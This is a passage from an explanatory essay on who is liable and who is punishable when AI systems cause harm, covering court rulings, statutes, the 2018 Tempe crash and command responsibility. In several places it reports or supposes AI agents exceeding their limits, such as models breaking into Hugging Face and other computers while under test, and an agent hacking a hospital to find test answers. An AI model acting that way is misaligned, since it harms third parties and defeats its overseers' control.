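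Agency law normally makes a principal liable for what its agent did, but in this case it lets Mobley sue the agent. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The surviving claims allege discriminatory effects and don't require proof of intent. She decided only whether Mobley's allegations could support a claim. The ruling also depends on how discrimination laws define an employer, so it would not help the pedestrian.

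### Google's AI summaries

German courts have taken a more direct approach by treating the system's words as the company's own. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich considered AI summaries that Google had shown above its search results. Anyone who searched for a certain publisher together with the German word for "scam" read that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search.

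The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, rejecting Google's argument that it merely displayed other people's information automatically. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the system had composed claims found in none of the linked pages, and that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. German law makes a search engine liable for its ordinary results only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Search engines get this leniency because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can manage without the summaries. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves.

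PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports a further reason: if the summaries enjoyed the same leniency as ordinary results, people harmed by a falsehood that the system had made up would have no legal recourse. On this reasoning, somebody must be responsible because there would otherwise be a gap. That would be a bad argument about blame, since wanting someone to blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy. It is a much better argument about who must correct the error, because Google can change the system and the publisher cannot.

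The publisher and its subsidiary also got only correction. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but did not award damages. German law does not require fault for such an order, though it generally does for damages. So if Google had taken every reasonable precaution, the publishers might have had a right to make it stop but not to compensation.

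The ruling is interim, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same result under different laws, and notes that one of the cases, from Hamm, may reach the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with another German decision and finds that the two courts took different approaches. It agrees that a provider loses most of the special protection for search engines once a court regards the output as the provider's own statement.

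The number of statements involved could be very large. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes and calculates that this means 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. His figure is too high because it assumes that every Google search produces a summary. Even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second, though most of these mistakes harm nobody.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

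The Munich court attributed the system's output to the company that built it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, attributed an AI assistant's actions to its user. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its users. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser on the user's computer to carry out. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, tried to block it, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A district court granted an injunction in March 2026.

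The Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not accessed them directly. Nor had it done so through the assistant, because the user gained access, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not gain access itself, since the court considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also noted that the statute is criminal, so ambiguities count against liability, and that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users.

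The ruling does not set a general rule that users are responsible for what their agents do, though some descriptions make it sound like one. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. If the assistant bought 100 kettles instead of one, the opinion would not settle who had to pay for the other 99.

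The result also depends on how Perplexity built the product. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns that a court might decide differently if an agent contacted the website directly, without going through the user's device. The law might then treat the user as the intruder in one case and the developer in the other, even if both assistants took the same instruction and made the same mistake. That distinction has little to do with who had control or knowledge, though it may be a sensible way to read a law against hacking.

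Eric Goldman, commenting on the case alongside McCarthy, asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who lets an assistant shop for her might be breaking a contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity in that complaint of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

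### California's ban on one excuse

Legislators can settle some of these questions before an accident happens. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The delivery firm could not argue in a California court that the robot, and not the firm, had injured the pedestrian.

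The statute removes one defence but does not make anyone liable. The pedestrian would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for her claim, and AB 316 doesn't specify whether the developer, deployer or user is liable. Defendants can still present other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, the firm could try to show that a passer-by had kicked the robot.

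Foreseeability is the difficult exception. Suppose the developer calls an expert who testifies, as Matthias would, that nobody could have predicted what the trained model would do. A court will have to decide whether this is a forbidden argument about autonomy or permitted evidence about foreseeability. The decision matters little in the robot case, because collisions with pedestrians are a foreseeable type of harm. But if a system caused a kind of harm nobody had imagined, the developer might defeat a negligence claim with much the same argument that AB 316 was supposed to exclude.

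### Cars without a driver at fault

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. Before a car can legally count as self-driving, a company must register as its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives. The company, which will usually be the manufacturer or software developer, must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can meet its obligations. Regulators can then fine it or order it to fix a fault. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

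The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". She is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but she can lose this immunity if she ignores a request to take over. She remains responsible for matters such as insuring the car. A car that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator instead. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

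Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever else is liable, such as the manufacturer, so the technical dispute is between two companies that can afford experts.

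Germany needed fewer changes. Since 1909 the keeper of a motor vehicle, who is usually its owner, has been liable for injuries it causes in operation, even without fault. Today the main exception is force majeure. The rule does not depend on anyone driving, so it works equally well for vehicles that drive themselves. Lawmakers raised the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million per accident when an automated driving system causes the harm. In 2021 they also required autonomous vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, who can switch them off remotely.

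The keeper's strict liability normally excludes vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h, so it would not cover injuries caused by a delivery robot that travels at 6 km/h. The 2021 law removed this exclusion for vehicles with an autonomous driving function while they drive themselves. But a vehicle must meet the law's technical requirements to fall into that category, and a small pavement robot may not meet them.

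The need for such laws may suggest that a responsibility gap existed, and Britain did have at least a serious gap in compensation. A victim there normally had to prove that a driver had been careless, and a passenger whose car was driving itself might have had a good excuse. That would have left the victim with only a product claim, which required proof of a defect. In Germany the same victim could already have claimed from the car's keeper. The cars could be identical in both countries, so the gap came from a rule that depended on a driver's fault, and not from machine learning alone.

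AB 316 is weaker evidence, because legislatures sometimes ban an argument that would have failed anyway. Air Canada made a version of that argument and lost, even though no such statute was in force. None of these laws shows a gap in blame or closes one, since making a careful company pay does not make it blameworthy. But a statute can give a company clear duties, and people can fairly blame the company if it later neglects them.

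### Making the system a legal person

A more radical solution is to hold the system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. A legal person doesn't need a mind. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and go to court.

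Defenders of personhood say that if the delivery robot were a legal person with its own insurance, the pedestrian could sue it without finding out which of several firms had trained, modified or supervised it. Personhood could also make agency law easier to apply, because an AI system with legal duties could commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. For safety reasons, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that a system whose goals conflict with ours would then have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them.

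The main objection is that personhood would shield the humans behind the machine from liability. Suppose the delivery firm gives each robot $50,000 and the law makes the robot solely liable for its accidents. The pedestrian would recover 5% of her $1 million loss, and the firm would keep the profits from its other robots. A law could prevent this by requiring every robot to carry $1 million of insurance, but it could instead require the firm to carry it, as British law already does with cars. In either case the insurance would compensate the pedestrian, and the robot's personhood would add very little.

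Pope Leo XIV made a moral version of this objection on 30 October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His warning does not rule out every form of personhood, since a statute could keep the humans liable alongside the machine. But the more fully the statute kept them liable, the less reason there would be to make the machine liable too.

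History supports the Pope's worry. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and giving it legal status would not provide one.

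Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies. They separate whether a system has legal status from who answers for what it does, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat its conduct as intentional. For today's systems, attribution seems better than personhood. The pedestrian needs someone to pay her and explain what happened, and treating the robot as a person gives her neither payment nor an explanation unless a firm run by people answers for it.

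### Agents that outrun their principals

Treating an agent's acts as its principal's may seem artificial if the principal can neither follow nor understand what the agent does. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

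This is a fairly weak objection to making principals pay. Hospital managers can't perform surgery and may not understand it, but the hospital still pays when a surgeon it employs is careless. Vicarious liability has never required employers to understand their employees' work. The objection is much stronger against blaming principals, because blame does require knowledge, and against letting them claim that a system is safe merely because someone is "in charge".

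It also exposes a problem with scope. Suppose a lab tells an AI agent to test its own network, and the agent breaks into a stranger's computers because that helps it finish the test. A court could treat this as a bad way of doing the assigned job, like a courier's speeding. If the agent had instead been secretly working against the lab, it would look more like the auditor in *Morrison*, and the lab could argue that the agent was acting outside the scope of its work. A developer would therefore have a better defence if it had done a worse job of aligning its system.

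When a human employee acts outside the scope of employment, the victim can still sue the employee. Morrison's staff could have sued the auditor, although he was unlikely to have enough money. When an AI agent exceeds its scope, the victim has nobody else to sue. Courts that extend vicarious liability to AI should therefore follow *Bushey* and ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of running such a system. Under that test, an agent that pursues the wrong goal would usually be within scope.

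Choosing the right principal is harder. The law holds employers liable for harm their employees cause partly because employers profit from the work and can insure against accidents. A retired man who asks an AI assistant to renew his insurance has little control over how it works, makes no money from it and could not pay if it caused $5 million of damage while doing so. If he were treated as the principal, the victim could sue him but would probably not recover the money. The harbour authority in *Mersey Docks* is a better model, because the company that controls how the assistant works would remain liable even when someone else had told the assistant what to do.

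## Punishment when no human had a guilty mind

If a courier rides carelessly and injures someone, his employer may have to compensate the victim, but no court would send a blameless employer to prison. Criminal punishment condemns a person as a wrongdoer, so it should fall only on people who deserve it. The rules that make a firm pay for its robot's accidents therefore don't determine whom, if anyone, the state may punish.

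Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that there will often be nobody. His argument, slightly condensed, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When something does serious harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish.
2. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm.
3. Robots cannot deserve punishment.
4. The people who make and use them often don't deserve it either, or deserve too little to match the harm.
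5. So people will often want a punishment that nobody deserves.

A retribution gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm but no human had a guilty mind, so there is no one to blame. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation, because an insurance fund can pay a victim but cannot take the blame for anyone.

Harm by robots can increase without increasing the number of victims who have no culprit to blame. In the earlier example, couriers injured four people per million trips, three of them through carelessness, while robots injured one. Either way, one injury per million trips has no careless rider to blame. Replacing the couriers with robots prevents the other three, so a larger share of the victims have no culprit, but the number of such victims rises only if the robots make more trips than the couriers did.

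The premise about robots still seems right, although one of Danaher's reasons for it is now weaker. He doubted that machines would have even rough equivalents of beliefs and intentions, but AI agents now write out plans and follow them, which looks a lot like having intentions. Deserving punishment also requires an understanding of moral reasons, however, and, on Sparrow's view, a capacity to suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this objection in the military case. A developer can retrain or delete a model that misbehaves, but this is more like repairing it than giving it a punishment it deserves.

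### Whom people want to punish

Danaher supports his first premise with psychological research. People readily see an agent behind unexplained movement, punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and choose penalties more by what the offender deserves than by what would deter others. Most of this evidence concerns people punishing other people, but later experiments have studied attitudes toward punishing machines.

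*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents about harm done in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human, working either alone or under supervision. The wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans on a scale from 0 to 3. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer. Yet most doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting it own the assets it would need to pay for harm. A replication with 244 people supported these findings.

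Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapted Sparrow's story of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They analysed answers from 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Half the versions had a human pilot and half had an AI system, and in all of them a general had sent the aircraft out. Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was human or AI. They were also quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

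The results change when a human and a machine share the controls. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one able to override the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

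*Hiding Behind Machines* describes a laboratory experiment that used punishment to measure blame. Its results suggest that people who fully delegate a harmful decision escape punishment more easily when they delegate it to a machine than to another person.

These experiments support the premise that people want someone punished, although respondents gave up nothing by saying so in a survey. They also suggest that people easily misplace blame, and may put too much on a person sitting at the controls and too little on someone who chose to use the machine and then left the room.

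### Whether an unmet wish is a loss

Retributivists think wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it. They have no reason to regret a retribution gap as such, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that frustrated people might punish scapegoats, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. He adds that opponents of retribution could use the gap to win support for a system that aims only to prevent harm, which would be unwelcome only to retributivists.

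Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that people should learn to control the wish for retribution, as they might an unconscious bias. He borrows an evolutionary argument from Isaac Wiegman. Anger probably evolved because punishing others had useful consequences, such as deterrence. People would therefore feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not they did, so the feeling is poor evidence that punishment has any value apart from its consequences.

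If this argument works, it counts just as much against punishing a drunk driver for retribution. But it isn't needed for robots, because even committed retributivists oppose punishing the innocent. An unmet wish to punish is therefore not a moral loss in itself, although acting on it can do harm. Kraaijeveld mentions that after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to another company, Waymo.

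Victims may also want a public acknowledgement that something went wrong, and an explanation. A good inquiry can provide both without anyone being convicted.

### Four kinds of guilty mind

Danaher's premise about makers and users depends on what counts as a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a draft that has influenced many American states, lists four kinds: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a lab tells an AI agent to pass a test, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computer system to look for the answers and disables the system.

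Nobody at the lab acted with the purpose of causing the injury. Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. That may be a fair way to decide who pays the hospital bills, but using that presumption to convict an engineer would punish her for an intention she never had.

Knowing that an act will cause a result means being aware that the result is practically certain. The delivery firm that expects five injuries in five million trips is more than 99% sure that its robots will hurt somebody this year. If that counted as knowingly injuring people, every large haulage firm would be guilty too, however careful it was. An offence of knowingly causing injury leaves little room to consider whether the risk was worth taking, so it makes more sense to apply it to particular acts than to a year's trips taken together.

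Recklessness is the most promising basis for prosecution when nobody wanted the harm. It means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A manager would probably be reckless if she ran the hospital test without a monitor to meet a deadline after reading that the lab's agents kept reaching the internet. But if an engineer saw the warning and a manager who had not heard about it ordered the test, perhaps neither is guilty. A civil court can attribute both people's knowledge to the company, but it is much harder to justify imprisoning one person for what another knew.

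A person can be criminally negligent without being aware of a risk if they should have noticed it and their failure to do so was a gross departure from reasonable care. In the earlier example, a lab was careless to skip monitoring that would have cost $50,000 and saved an expected $100,000. A jury might make the lab pay damages for that, but it would be very unlikely to find the manager criminally negligent. Many offences also require more than negligence.

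### Intent in the hacking laws

Criminal liability depends heavily on the exact wording of an offence, as the laws against hacking show. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, lawyers disagreed about whether the companies could have committed a crime.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a plausible case under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One clause covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some internet access.

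Under this clause, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and the lab wanted its models to stay inside the test. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for access from knowledge to intention, partly to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. Copying files may not count as damage, since the Act defines damage as impairing data or a system.

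The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had written the program to enter other people's computers, though he had not meant to cause so much damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court accepted that a carmaker might be liable for a remote software update with unintended effects, but the company had sent the update on purpose. A lab whose model escapes from a test has not decided to enter anyone's computer.

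In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it can't remove an element of the offence. The Act also lets victims sue for damages, but only if somebody has violated it, so the same problem arises in civil cases.

British law has a similar structure. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which seems to have been absent in this incident. Other sections cover recklessness about impairing a computer or causing serious damage, but only if the defendant knew their conduct was unauthorised. The firm sees a possible gap in the law, since negligently or recklessly releasing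 a system that can do serious harm online may not be an offence.

That looks right for an accident, but the defence gets weaker with each escape. If a lab's agents had escaped from almost every test of a certain kind, and it ran the same kind of test again without changes, a jury might doubt that it had really wanted them to stay inside.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

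NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US federal accident investigators, reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
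| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

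Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision entirely, not if it could only make one less severe. At maximum braking, the car would have slowed by about 20 mph in one second. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its own system working. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

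Matthias's excuse is weak here. The classification errors may have been hard to predict, but people had chosen to discard the tracking history, delay the braking and rely on the driver.

Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Either way, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The car's stopping distance supports this conclusion, since a driver at 44 mph who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the car allowed would have stopped in about 170 feet, half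 the distance at which the system first detected Herzberg.

Uber had made inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. In the year before the crash it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department.

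The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. In March 2019 Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company, and she gave no reasons in her letter. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty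 to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

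One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. The managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage.

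Vasquez is a less sympathetic example, because she had working brakes and was not watching the road. She deserved some blame, so the crash is not a pure retribution gap. The prosecutor was fair in telling the judge that Vasquez had "one job", but her lawyer was also right that Uber shared the blame. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed when Vasquez stopped watching. The alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a human driver to respond.

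So although Vasquez was not strictly a scapegoat, the punishment was lopsided. She got a conviction and three years of probation for a lapse that her employer had made more likely, while nobody who designed the system or supervised the testing was charged. Britain's immunity for the person in charge of a self-driving car wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't protect a test driver whose job is to supervise an unfinished system.

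### Punishing companies and reckless releases

If the fault lies in how a company works, prosecuting the company may be fairer than searching for one guilty employee. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But this usually requires a guilty employee, so it helps little when nobody had the necessary state of mind.

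England had a worse version of this problem, because prosecutors had to find a guilty person at the top of the company. They could not do so after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, and the ferry company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The Act would have fitted the Tempe case much better, since the investigators' criticisms of Uber concerned supervision, staffing and risk assessment. However, it covers only deaths, and a court can't imprison a company. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were dissatisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

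A few offences apply to executives personally. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. He was fined $250. Such a low standard is easier to accept for a small penalty than for years in prison.

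*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes new offences for AI agents, partly because they can now hire people. On one platform, an agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Suppose an agent told to furnish a flat cheaply hires a courier to collect a sofa that isn't for sale, and the courier thinks the job is legitimate. The law normally holds the person who used an innocent helper responsible, but the agent is not a person and its user never asked for a theft.

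Krook would make it an offence for users to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, which is easy to defend because they choose to do so. He would also make users and the people whom agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability is much harder to defend. Most people know that AI agents make mistakes, but that knowledge does not make someone a thief for asking an agent to find a sofa. Danaher objects to stretching recklessness to cover everyone who builds a highly autonomous machine, because retribution must not exceed what people deserve, and the same objection applies here.

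Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of an offence of recklessly releasing or running a dangerous system. Such an offence avoids this unfairness. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone knew of a serious and unjustified risk and took it anyway, but not that anyone wanted the system to commit a crime. The offence could apply even if nobody got hurt. Arizona's endangerment law already works like this, but only for risks of death or physical injury, so it would not cover a lab whose agents might steal data.

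Proving awareness would still be difficult. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved any reduction in safeguards, because a documented analysis can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. The same analysis can also be the prosecution's best evidence if it shows that a manager read about the danger and approved the test without a good reason. A company that avoided finding out about the danger would have no such record, so the offence would also need to cover gross negligence.

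## Command responsibility and autonomous weapons

The supermarket president in *Park* paid a $250 fine for failing to fix a problem that he had the authority to fix. Command responsibility is a similar but much harsher rule, under which military commanders can go to prison for atrocities they neither ordered nor knew about. If the doctrine covered autonomous weapons, the commander would be the responsible person that Sparrow could not find.

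### From Yamashita to Article 28

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's forces in the Philippines in October 1944. Early the next year, troops nominally under him killed tens of thousands of civilians in Manila. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his men, so they did not have to show that he had ordered the killings. His lawyers answered that the American advance had wrecked his communications. A military commission sentenced him to death, the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in *In re Yamashita* (1946), and the US Army hanged him. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that nobody had even accused Yamashita of knowing about the crimes.

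Later versions of the doctrine pay more attention to what the commander knew. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces it through a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). To convict a military commander under Article 28, the prosecution must prove that:

1. she had effective control over certain forces;
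2. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of her failure to control them properly;
3. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
4. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the competent authorities.

The "should have known" standard covers culpable ignorance, but only for military commanders. A civilian superior must at least have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

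A prosecution can fail on the last element. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, for murders, rapes and pillaging by his militia in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country.

### A mistake on a farm road

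Suppose a colonel sends out the robot that Simpson and Müller imagined, which attacks pickup trucks that have machine guns mounted on the back. The robot mistakes an irrigation pipe for a gun barrel and kills a farmer and his two sons.

Much of Article 28 seems to fit. The colonel is a commander, and she could have kept the robot away from farmland or recalled it. If test reports had described such errors, she should have known of the danger. But a court would also have to find that her forces committed a crime, and the obvious candidate is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The robot cannot form the intent that crime requires, and even if it could, it would have intended to hit an armed truck rather than civilians.

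A human gunner who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty either, because a mistake about the facts is a defence when it rules out the required intent. Since the gunner would have committed no crime, his commander would not be liable under Article 28. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses a comparison with human mistakes to argue that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller that the gap lies in the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they have little or no control over how a weapon selects its targets.

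Heller's comparison is strong for honest mistakes. Under Himmelreich's test, a gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible, and the gunner would not have been a war criminal. The comparison fails for Sparrow's aircraft, which deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime, and his commander might be guilty under Article 28, but neither conviction is possible if a machine replaces the pilot.

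The doctrine still works normally if a soldier deliberately uses the robot to kill villagers, because he is the subordinate who commits the crime and the robot is his weapon.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Some lawyers would treat the weapon itself as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue for this when the weapon is software that attacks computers and can choose its own targets. One of their examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The site had no internet connection, so the worm could not communicate with its operators once it was inside.

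Buchan and Tsagourias point out that soldiers also make independent decisions, but within a system of orders, training and supervision that limits them. An autonomous weapon operates within a similar system. Its commander controls it by technical means instead of personal authority, but Buchan and Tsagourias do not think this prevents it from being a subordinate.

Spadaro (2023) disagrees in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The trial judges in *Bemba* listed ten signs of effective control over forces, including the power to promote and discipline people and the commander's standing as a representative of the group's ideology. These make no sense for a machine. An officer can deploy, withdraw or replace a weapon, but she can do the same with a howitzer, which nobody considers her subordinate. Military training also assumes that soldiers have common sense and basic morality, and that punishment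 can deter them when training fails.

Spadaro also objects that the doctrine requires a complete crime, including its mental element, by someone whom a court could punish. She adds that attributing the crime to the weapon's human operator raises similar difficulties. If the operator honestly expected the robot to attack armed trucks, he did not intend to attack farmers.

The objection about control may weaken as weapons improve. A system that takes written orders, reports back and asks for clarification is more like a soldier than a howitzer is, and a future treaty could classify it as a subordinate. But command responsibility also requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, and a court could meet that requirement only by treating the robot's act as a crime without a guilty mind. The colonel would then be a war criminal because she should have known that a machine might make a mistake,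 and her carelessness would be the only fault in the case. Spadaro notes that critics already complain that the doctrine punishes superiors beyond their own culpability, even when it is applied to atrocities that human troops intended.

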